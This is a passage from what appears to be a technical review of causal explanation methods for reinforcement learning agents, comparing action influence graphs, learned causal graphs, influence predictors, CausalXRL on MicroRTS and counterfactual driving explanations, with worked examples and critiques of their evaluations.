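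Two experiments, neither of which Yu and colleagues ran, could distinguish between the readings. A researcher could record new games in which the number of workers varies at random and run the test again. If the arrow appeared, the original graph had left out a fact about the game. The researcher could also change the number of workers in the agent's input and see whether its choices changed. If they didn't, the missing arrow would also match the agent's behaviour.

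Their results on learning don't settle the question either. In CartPole, LunarLander and Build-Marine, agents trained on the sparse causal model earned returns very close to those of agents trained on dense models, in which every input can affect every output. The sparse-model agents also learned faster than an agent trained without a model in CartPole and in the LunarLander version with separate engine commands, and they reached higher returns in Build-Marine. So the missing arrows did little harm compared with the dense models. But the dense models could have represented the effect of workers on income and still gave no great advantage, probably because their training data had the same gap.

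*Distal Explanations* proposes learning better graphs by influencing how the agent explores. This could help in Build-Marine, where a short period of building workers at random would probably reveal the missing arrow. If the agent also trains on the extra exploration, the graph can improve and the agent can learn about workers. If the program gathers the extra data without training the agent on it, the graph becomes a better description of the game but a worse guide to what the agent had a chance to learn.

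A person drawing the graph runs the same risk, because people add their own knowledge to it. The next table compares the hand-drawn StarCraft II graph with the graph learned in Build-Marine, a different and smaller task.

| True fact about the game | Hand-drawn graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks produce units | included | included |
| Depots limit the number of units | included | included |
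| Barracks require a depot | missing | included |
| Building costs money | missing, no variable for money | included |
| Workers bring in money | missing, no variable for money | missing |

The hand-drawn graph has gaps where its builders simplified the game, and the learned graph has a gap where the agent did not explore. A builder who added a variable for money would surely also draw an arrow to it from workers. The explanation could then be that the agent builds a worker to raise its income, even if the agent had no experience that could teach it that workers raise income.

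### Learning the variables as well

Even when the arrows are learned from data, someone has to choose the variables. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds, too many for causal discovery, so Yu and colleagues reduced them to six by hand. They call this dependence on known variables a weakness of their method. They also estimate that causal discovery time grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so twice as many variables would take about eight times as long.

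Sergei Volodin's 2021 thesis at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, *CauseOccam*, presents a method that Yu and colleagues describe as extracting hidden variables from complex observations and learning a sparse causal graph of them. They say the graph helps people understand the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. Learned variables are also harder to use in explanations. An explanation can mention "barracks" because a person chose and named that variable, but a variable that a program extracts from images has no name until someone works out what it represents.

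The agent in Herlau and Larsen (2022) learns a sparse causal graph and uses it during training, which ties the graph more closely to the agent. If an agent relies on its graph to choose actions, a missing arrow can directly change what it does, as well as giving a clue about its experience. The link is looser in Build-Marine, where the causal model supplies the practice games but the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the graph when it acts.

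### Explaining without a graph

Alabdulkarim and colleagues avoid causal graphs altogether. The extra models behind their experiential explanations, called influence predictors, each learn about a single source of reward, such as a goal or a type of dangerous object. A predictor's estimate for taking action a in state s is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c on this step, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The formula uses the size of the reward without its sign, so a strong danger and a strong attraction both give high numbers.

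In their grid world, γ is 0.5 and touching a dangerous object gives a reward of −1. The estimate is therefore 1 when the object is one move away, 0.5 at two moves, 0.25 at three and 0.125 at four. Because of the maximum, the estimate reflects how quickly the agent could reach the object, not how likely it is to do so.

When a user asks why the agent went down and not up, the program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's output over the states along them. If the upper route has four states that are 3, 2, 2 and 3 moves from the object, its average is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.375. A lower route with states 5, 5, 4 and 5 moves away has an average of about 0.08. A template turns this difference into a statement that going down feels safer.

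The method needs no arrows, but someone still has to divide the reward into sources and give them names that users will understand. The program also needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment to produce the two routes. In StarCraft II, the sources could be destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The program could then show that building a depot leads to more destroyed buildings than building barracks does, but not that the depot helps by making room for a larger army. An action influence graph supplies those intermediate steps.

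A second test suggests that predictors can recover part of such a sequence if the environment rewards the steps along the way. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, to dig for a diamond, which first requires wood, a table and a series of better pickaxes. They used 15 predictors, most of them for a single achievement such as collecting coal. Each predictor's estimate rose until the agent reached the achievement and then dropped, so a plot of the estimates shows the order in which the agent pursues its goals. The plot would not show these steps if the agent were rewarded only for the diamond, because there would be a single source of reward.

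To check the predictors against the agent, they subtracted the estimates for negative rewards from those for positive ones and chose the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time in the grid world, and a classifier trained on the same estimates reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one estimate was above 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds. In Crafter, the combined estimates differed from the agent's own by an average of 3.13% over nine runs, all on the same map. They report no results from participants for Crafter, so the evidence that these explanations help people comes only from the grid world.

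Influence predictors also depend on what the agent has explored, because they learn only from its steps and don't affect where it goes. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that states which matter less for reaching positive rewards appear less often in the data, so both the predictors and the policy make more errors there. A user who asks why the agent didn't take an unusual route is asking about such states.

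## Larger state spaces, continuous actions and many units

Madumal and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested their causal models on tasks with at most 14 state variables, and none of their StarCraft II tasks is the full game. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses a cut-down version with nine variables and two custom maps on which the agent has five actions, but these maps share only units and scenery with the full game. In Build-Marine, the agent chooses what to build, and simple rules determine where it goes. A player of the full game directs dozens of units across a large map. Tasks of that size have more actions, continuous controls, observations that aren't divided into meaningful variables, and many units acting at once.

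### An equation for every action

An action influence model can need a separate equation for every pair of action and variable. The six domains that Madumal and colleagues tested have at most 56 such pairs, and a computer can fit that many linear equations in a fraction of a second. A shortage of data for each action is a more serious limit. If an action accounts for 1% of 150,000 recorded steps, its equations are fitted to 1,500 steps, which may all come from similar situations.

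Yu and colleagues learn a single model for all actions, so Build-Marine needs 6 equations instead of 30 (five actions times six variables). Data on common actions also help to fit the effects of rare ones, but the results are misleading if the actions work in different ways.

The case study in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* also uses one model for all actions and scores each variable by its influence on the model's predictions. The survey reports that these scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did. This is a weak test, because a method that gave every state the same scores would show no variation and explain nothing.

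### Continuous controls

An engine that can fire at any strength has infinitely many settings, and a graph can't have a label for each. Dividing the range into levels works only for machines with few controls. Ten levels for each of LunarLander's two throttles give 100 actions and, with ten outputs to predict, up to 1,000 equations. BipedalWalker has four controls, so ten levels for each give 10,000 actions and up to 140,000 equations. Madumal and colleagues left continuous actions to future work after their equations did worst in BipedalWalker.

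Yu and colleagues demonstrated an attention network in LunarLander that computes a weight for any throttle setting, so the throttle does not need to be divided into levels. An arrow can appear abruptly, however, because the explanation only shows arrows whose weights pass a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and a weight rises from 0.09 to 0.11 as the throttle moves from 0.49 to 0.50, the explanation gains an arrow although almost nothing has changed. Drawing thicker arrows for larger weights would avoid the jump.

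Driving researchers group continuous controls into named manoeuvres. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, call them macro actions. Each is a small program with a condition for starting, a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and a condition for stopping. For example, a lane change can start when the neighbouring lane is free and stops when the car reaches it. Gyevnár and colleagues tested a hand-written set of manoeuvres and a simpler set that records only whether a car is speeding up, slowing down, or turning left or right.

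Named manoeuvres would give an action influence graph a finite list of labels but lose detail, since gentle braking and an emergency stop would both count as slowing down. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a study in which explanations that named only manoeuvres had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that explanations also need details such as relative position and acceleration.

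### Choosing the variables

Raw observations are a problem even when the actions are simple. When Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on the game MicroRTS, they had more variables to reduce than the hundreds Yu and colleagues had in StarCraft II. The MicroRTS map has 16 × 16 squares, and 27 numbers describe what each square contains, including a unit's type, owner, health and current action. That makes 6,912 numbers and nearly 48 million ordered pairs to test. Few of the resulting arrows would mean anything to a player, since they would link items such as the health of whatever stands on one square to the owner of whatever stands on another.

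Zhang and colleagues replace these numbers with features that experts suggest, such as the number of the agent's workers or of the enemy's barracks. Programs can find some concepts automatically, but people still have to group the results, discard some and match others to familiar ideas.

In one procedure for complex environments, a group of experts chooses the features. The experts watch a varied sample of recorded play and independently propose features, giving a definition and a reason for each. They then discuss disputed proposals while looking at the same stretch of play, so one expert can change the outcome by pointing to a case where a feature fails. After the discussion they vote, and a feature's score is the share of accepting votes, weighted by each expert's confidence. If experts with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 accept a feature and one with confidence 0.5 rejects it, the score is 1.5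 / 2.0 = 0.75. Programmers then write a rule that computes each accepted feature and check it against experts' judgments of new positions.

This procedure can show that several experts understand a feature, but not that the agent uses it. Unit counts also omit each unit's position and health, which the agent observes. CausalXRL would give the same graph for two game states with equal counts at the same point in the game, even if an enemy unit stood next to the agent's base in one and across the map in the other.

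### Many units at once

In one position from the study with eight experts, the agent has eight workers. Each can move, attack, harvest, deliver resources, build or do nothing. Even without counting directions and targets, this gives 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations of orders, too many to label individually in an action influence model.

Zhang and colleagues therefore remove actions from the arrows, for two reasons. First, each type of unit has fixed abilities, so a label adds little. For example, the agent's attacking units can only destroy things, so an arrow from them to the enemy's base would appear whenever they were destroying it, as anyone watching the game could see. Second, an arrow between two unit counts can reflect many simultaneous actions by both sides, so no single action describes it.

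### How CausalXRL finds its arrows

CausalXRL replays games played by a trained agent and converts every step into feature values, keeping only the steps on which some feature changed. For each ordered pair of features, it then estimates how the value of the first affects the change in the second by the next kept step. For example, it estimates how the agent's number of barracks affects the change in its number of Ranged units (which attack from a distance).

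The estimate comes from Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up the rough predictions of many small trees, each based on a few questions about the inputs. The method produces many plausible versions of the model, so it gives a range of estimates instead of one. The inputs are the number of barracks and all the other features except the one whose change the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues also include the game step, because events at similar stages of a game can otherwise look like cause and effect.

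The effect of barracks, given the values x of the other inputs, is

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where f is the fitted model. CausalXRL first rescales numerical features, so 0 stands for the average value and 1 for one standard deviation above it. If games have 1.5 barracks on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula compares 2 barracks with 1.5 while the other inputs stay the same.

The program draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Estimates from 0.1 to 0.6 would produce an arrow, but estimates from −0.1 to 0.9 would not, even though most of them are positive.

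The global graph summarises all recorded games by combining estimates from many positions, so it includes an arrow only if the effect has the same sign in almost all of them. If extra barracks lead to more Ranged units only when the agent has money, the estimates will be near zero for positions where it has little, and the graph may omit the arrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar positions and drawing an arrow if any group shows a consistent effect.

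The local graph applies the same fitted models to a single position. Each arrow is labelled with the average estimate, which gives the direction and strength of the effect. In one published example, the agent is building barracks while the enemy is producing a Heavy unit, which does more damage per attack than any other unit. The local graph has a positive arrow from the agent's barracks to its Ranged units and a negative one from its Ranged units to the enemy's Heavy units. A player could read this as a plan to build barracks, train Ranged units and destroy the Heavy unit. The agent's own Ranged and Heavy units also reduce each other (−0.88 and −0.55), since resources spent on one are unavailable for the other. An action influence graph can't contain such a loop.

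In the game that followed, a Ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a Heavy unit. When the researchers simulated building a Heavy unit instead, it also destroyed a Heavy unit. Both results agree with the graph, but anyone who knew the rules would expect a combat unit to destroy enemy units sometimes.

### What is lost without action labels

The argument from fixed abilities holds for some arrows, such as one from fighting units to a base they are destroying, where the label "attack" adds nothing. But barracks in MicroRTS can produce three kinds of unit, so more barracks lead to more Ranged units only if the agent orders them. A label marks this condition. Without it, the strength of the arrow combines what barracks make possible with how often this agent uses them to train Ranged units. An agent that never trained Ranged units would have no such arrow, although the rules of its game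 would be the same.

This mixture suits the aim of Zhang and colleagues, who want a readable model of the agent's behaviour rather than of the game's rules. It also makes the graph depend on the opponent. In their MicroRTS games, the opponent was a program that had won a 2020 competition, and a different one might have built fewer Heavy units or protected them better.

The missing labels also limit which questions a user can ask. To find out why an agent built barracks, a user of CausalXRL can replace "build barracks" with "have more barracks" and follow the arrows from there. This substitution fails for moving a unit, which changes no unit count, and it is awkward for an attack, which can change several. A program also can't find distal actions from the graph, because it needs the labels on a causal chain to do so.

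Labels for general orders, such as "train Ranged units", might be a workable compromise. The objection about simultaneous actions would still apply to some arrows, since the number of enemy Heavy units can fall after several attacks or fail to grow because the enemy built something else. This objection is a better reason for omitting labels than the argument from fixed abilities. Zhang and colleagues left action influence models out of their tests because the two kinds of graph explain different things, so there is no measurement of how much the labels would help.

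### Accuracy and speed

To test whether the local graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues include the action as a node and predict it from its direct causes. Each cause has its own tree model, which also uses features that are not causes of the action. The final prediction combines these models, weighted by the strength of each cause's arrow. The next table compares the results with those of a linear model and an ordinary decision tree, which predict the action directly from the state. PongDuel is a version of Pong with two agents. The last three columns give the time each algorithm took to construct a causal graph.

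| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

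CausalXRL also beat the decision tree in the two environments with more than one agent. Its gain over the linear model grows from 2.9 percentage points in CartPole to 10.7 in MicroRTS-Lite, which fits the paper's description of much larger gains in the more complex environments. However, its gain over the decision tree is smaller in PongDuel (1.9 points) than in LunarLander (3.6).

These gains may not come from the causal graph. CausalXRL adds up the predictions of many trees, which is usually more accurate than using a single tree. A fairer baseline would use the same tree model with all the features and no graph. If it also reached 86% in MicroRTS-Lite, the graph would make the prediction easier to read but no more accurate.

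Zhang and colleagues also left out of the test any steps where the action had no causes in the graph, and they do not report how many. If the action had causes on 70% of steps, a score of 86% would mean correct predictions on only 60% of all steps. The omitted steps might also be the hardest to predict, since a missing arrow can mean that no feature had a clear effect on the action.

These scores are not direct evidence for the arrows in the MicroRTS explanations, because the graphs players saw connect unit counts and have no action node. A program could predict the agent's next action accurately and still be wrong about whether Ranged units reduce the number of enemy Heavy units. Testing that arrow would require adding Ranged units to many saved positions and letting the game continue.

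The speed advantage is large, but the comparison has gaps. PC and FCI are general algorithms that may test each pair of variables many times, while the method of Yu and colleagues needs only one test per pair. Zhang and colleagues describe CausalXRL as more efficient than the method of Yu and colleagues too, but they did not time that method.

The 0.5-second figure for MicroRTS-Lite is also surprisingly low. Fourteen features make 182 ordered pairs, which leaves less than 3 milliseconds for each. That is very little time to fit a Bayesian tree model, so the figure may cover only drawing arrows from already trained models.

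Zhang and colleagues say that finding and displaying causal relationships among hundreds of variables remains difficult. If the time to build a graph grew with the square of the number of features, as they estimate, a graph of 300 features would take about four minutes. Readability would then be the larger problem, because even if only 5% of the 89,700 ordered pairs of features had arrows, the graph would contain almost 4,500. Showing one position at a time, or only the arrows near a chosen feature, would help, but the user would need to know which feature to look at.

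### When a relevant variable is missing

The effect estimates are correct only if the features include everything that influences both the supposed cause and the result, an assumption called conditional ignorability. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that their data contain all relevant state variables. This is plausible for CartPole, where four numbers describe the whole state, but doubtful for a game they have reduced to unit counts.

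Suppose the agent trains Ranged units whenever enemy Heavy units approach its base, where its workers also attack the Heavy units. The Heavy units would then die more often in game states with many Ranged units, partly because the workers were nearby. The unit counts don't record how close the Heavy units are to the workers, so the model would attribute the workers' effect to the Ranged units.

The method's design creates another gap because the model that predicts the change in a feature does not use that feature's current value. An enemy with six Heavy units can lose more of them than an enemy with one. If the agent responds to many Heavy units by training Ranged units, the numbers of Heavy and Ranged units rise together, and the larger Heavy losses can look like an effect of the Ranged units. Including the current number of Heavy units as an input would remove this error.

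FCI, one of the two slower algorithms, is designed for data with hidden common causes. It can leave an arrow's direction open or indicate that something unmeasured may connect two variables. Part of CausalXRL's speed therefore comes from assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the 95% threshold for their global MicroRTS graph. Moving from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including those from the agent's bases to its workers and from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units. Both effects are real, since under the game's rules only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavy units. The arrow from bases to workers may have disappeared because the number of bases rarely changes. Raising the threshold to 99% removed both arrows between the agent's Ranged and Heavy units, the same trade-off that appears in the local example. Arrows that remain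 at every threshold are more credible, but, as in Build-Marine, a missing arrow doesn't mean there is no effect.

### Driving explanations without a causal graph

Traffic combines continuous controls with several agents that react to each other. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that structural causal models suit it poorly because a model that included every factor would be hard to read, could become too large to compute, and might need frequent recalculation as the situation changed. Their program, CEMA, has no causal graph, but it needs a simulator that can predict how traffic will develop and a person to define the features that explanations may mention, such as a car's average acceleration.

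To explain why a car changed lanes, CEMA returns to a moment before the lane change and simulates many possible continuations. In some of them the car changes lanes again, and in others it doesn't. Suppose that 40 of 100 simulations include the lane change, with these results:

| | Lane change (40 runs) | No lane change (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the destination | 20 seconds | 26 seconds |
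| Runs in which the car ahead slowed down | 36 (90%) | 18 (30%) |

The difference in travel time shows that the purpose of the lane change was to arrive sooner. The second row suggests what prompted it, because the car changed lanes far more often when the vehicle ahead slowed down. CEMA finds such patterns with a simple classifier that uses the other vehicles' behaviour to predict whether the car will change lanes. The published example also gives one answer about reaching the goal faster and another about a slower vehicle ahead.

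Because the simulations include the car's own decisions, CEMA can show whether a change in traffic goes together with a change in what the car does. An action influence graph can't do this. CEMA's explanations depend on how accurately the simulator predicts other drivers, but Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA still identified the right causes with a less accurate simulator and with many vehicles present. In their user study, people rated its explanations at least as highly as those written by other participants, and the explanations increased trust.

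A later program, AXIS, uses a language model to choose what to simulate. The language model can add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a different manoeuvre, or query what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each simulation it writes a provisional explanation, and it combines the results into a final answer when it stops making requests or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The language model does not drive the vehicles but explains their decisions.

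Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios of up to five vehicles. Ratings of how correct the explanations seemed rose by at least 7.7% for every model, and accuracy at predicting a vehicle's goal rose by 23% for four of them. Another language model gave the ratings and made the predictions, so these results don't show that people would learn as much from the explanations.

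### Causal links between drivers

*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) uses a structural causal model, but it studies human drivers filmed from above on German roads. The model has seven modules, which cover vehicle physics, the distances and collisions between vehicles, and how a driver plans and steers. In the graph that the method produces, actions are nodes rather than labels, and each arrow runs from one vehicle's action to an action by another vehicle that it caused.

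The method first estimates what mattered to a driver when making a decision. It simulates other actions the driver could have taken and gives higher scores to outcomes that resemble what happened. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these scores from five measures, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the avoidance of collisions. Using these weights, the method plans the driver's action twice, once in the observed situation and once in a copy where another vehicle did not act as it did. If the two plans differ enough, the method identifies the other vehicle's action as the cause of the driver's. One explanation is that a red car's overtaking made a green car slow down because the green driver prioritised safety.

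Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 highway scenes, each with two vehicles close together in one lane and several unrelated vehicles. The program had to find the link between the pair without reporting false ones. With a threshold above zero for how much the plans must differ, its best recall was 0.835, meaning it found 83.5% of the true links. Its best F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported links that were true, was 0.768. Only an earlier version of their own method had a higher F1 score in the comparison.

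The researchers treated a link as true if the two vehicles were close together, although no one had established that one driver reacted to the other. They also ignored the link's direction, so a program that confused cause and effect would score just as well. One of their examples shows another weakness of the test. Where a lane divides, the program correctly found an interaction between two vehicles, but only because the simulated plans had a vehicle leaving the road.

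The number of possible links also grows quickly when many agents act over many steps. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) starts from one agent's action and its total effect on the outcome. The action can affect the outcome through the environment or by changing what other agents do, and the paper's formula gives each agent and each state variable a share of the effect. In a traffic jam that began with one car braking, these shares could show how much of the effect came through the drivers behind that car and how much through road conditions.

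### Mobile networks and robots

*Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, 2026) applies structural causal models to an agent that controls a simulated wireless network. The program learns a model of the simulator's dynamics and rewards from data, so nobody has to write the equations by hand. It uses causal chains to explain, for example, why an action leads to a higher reward. The researchers report that the model closely matches the simulator and that the agent's performance drops very little. They don't state in the abstract how many variables the model has or whether its arrows carry actions. Like an action influence model, the learned model describes the environment more directly than the agent's choices.

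Howard and colleagues cite a causal method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that explains the failures of a single robot stacking blocks. Its causal model came from simulated attempts. A question about a failure, such as why a block fell, is about the physical world, so we can answer it with a model of the environment that doesn't describe how the robot chose its action.
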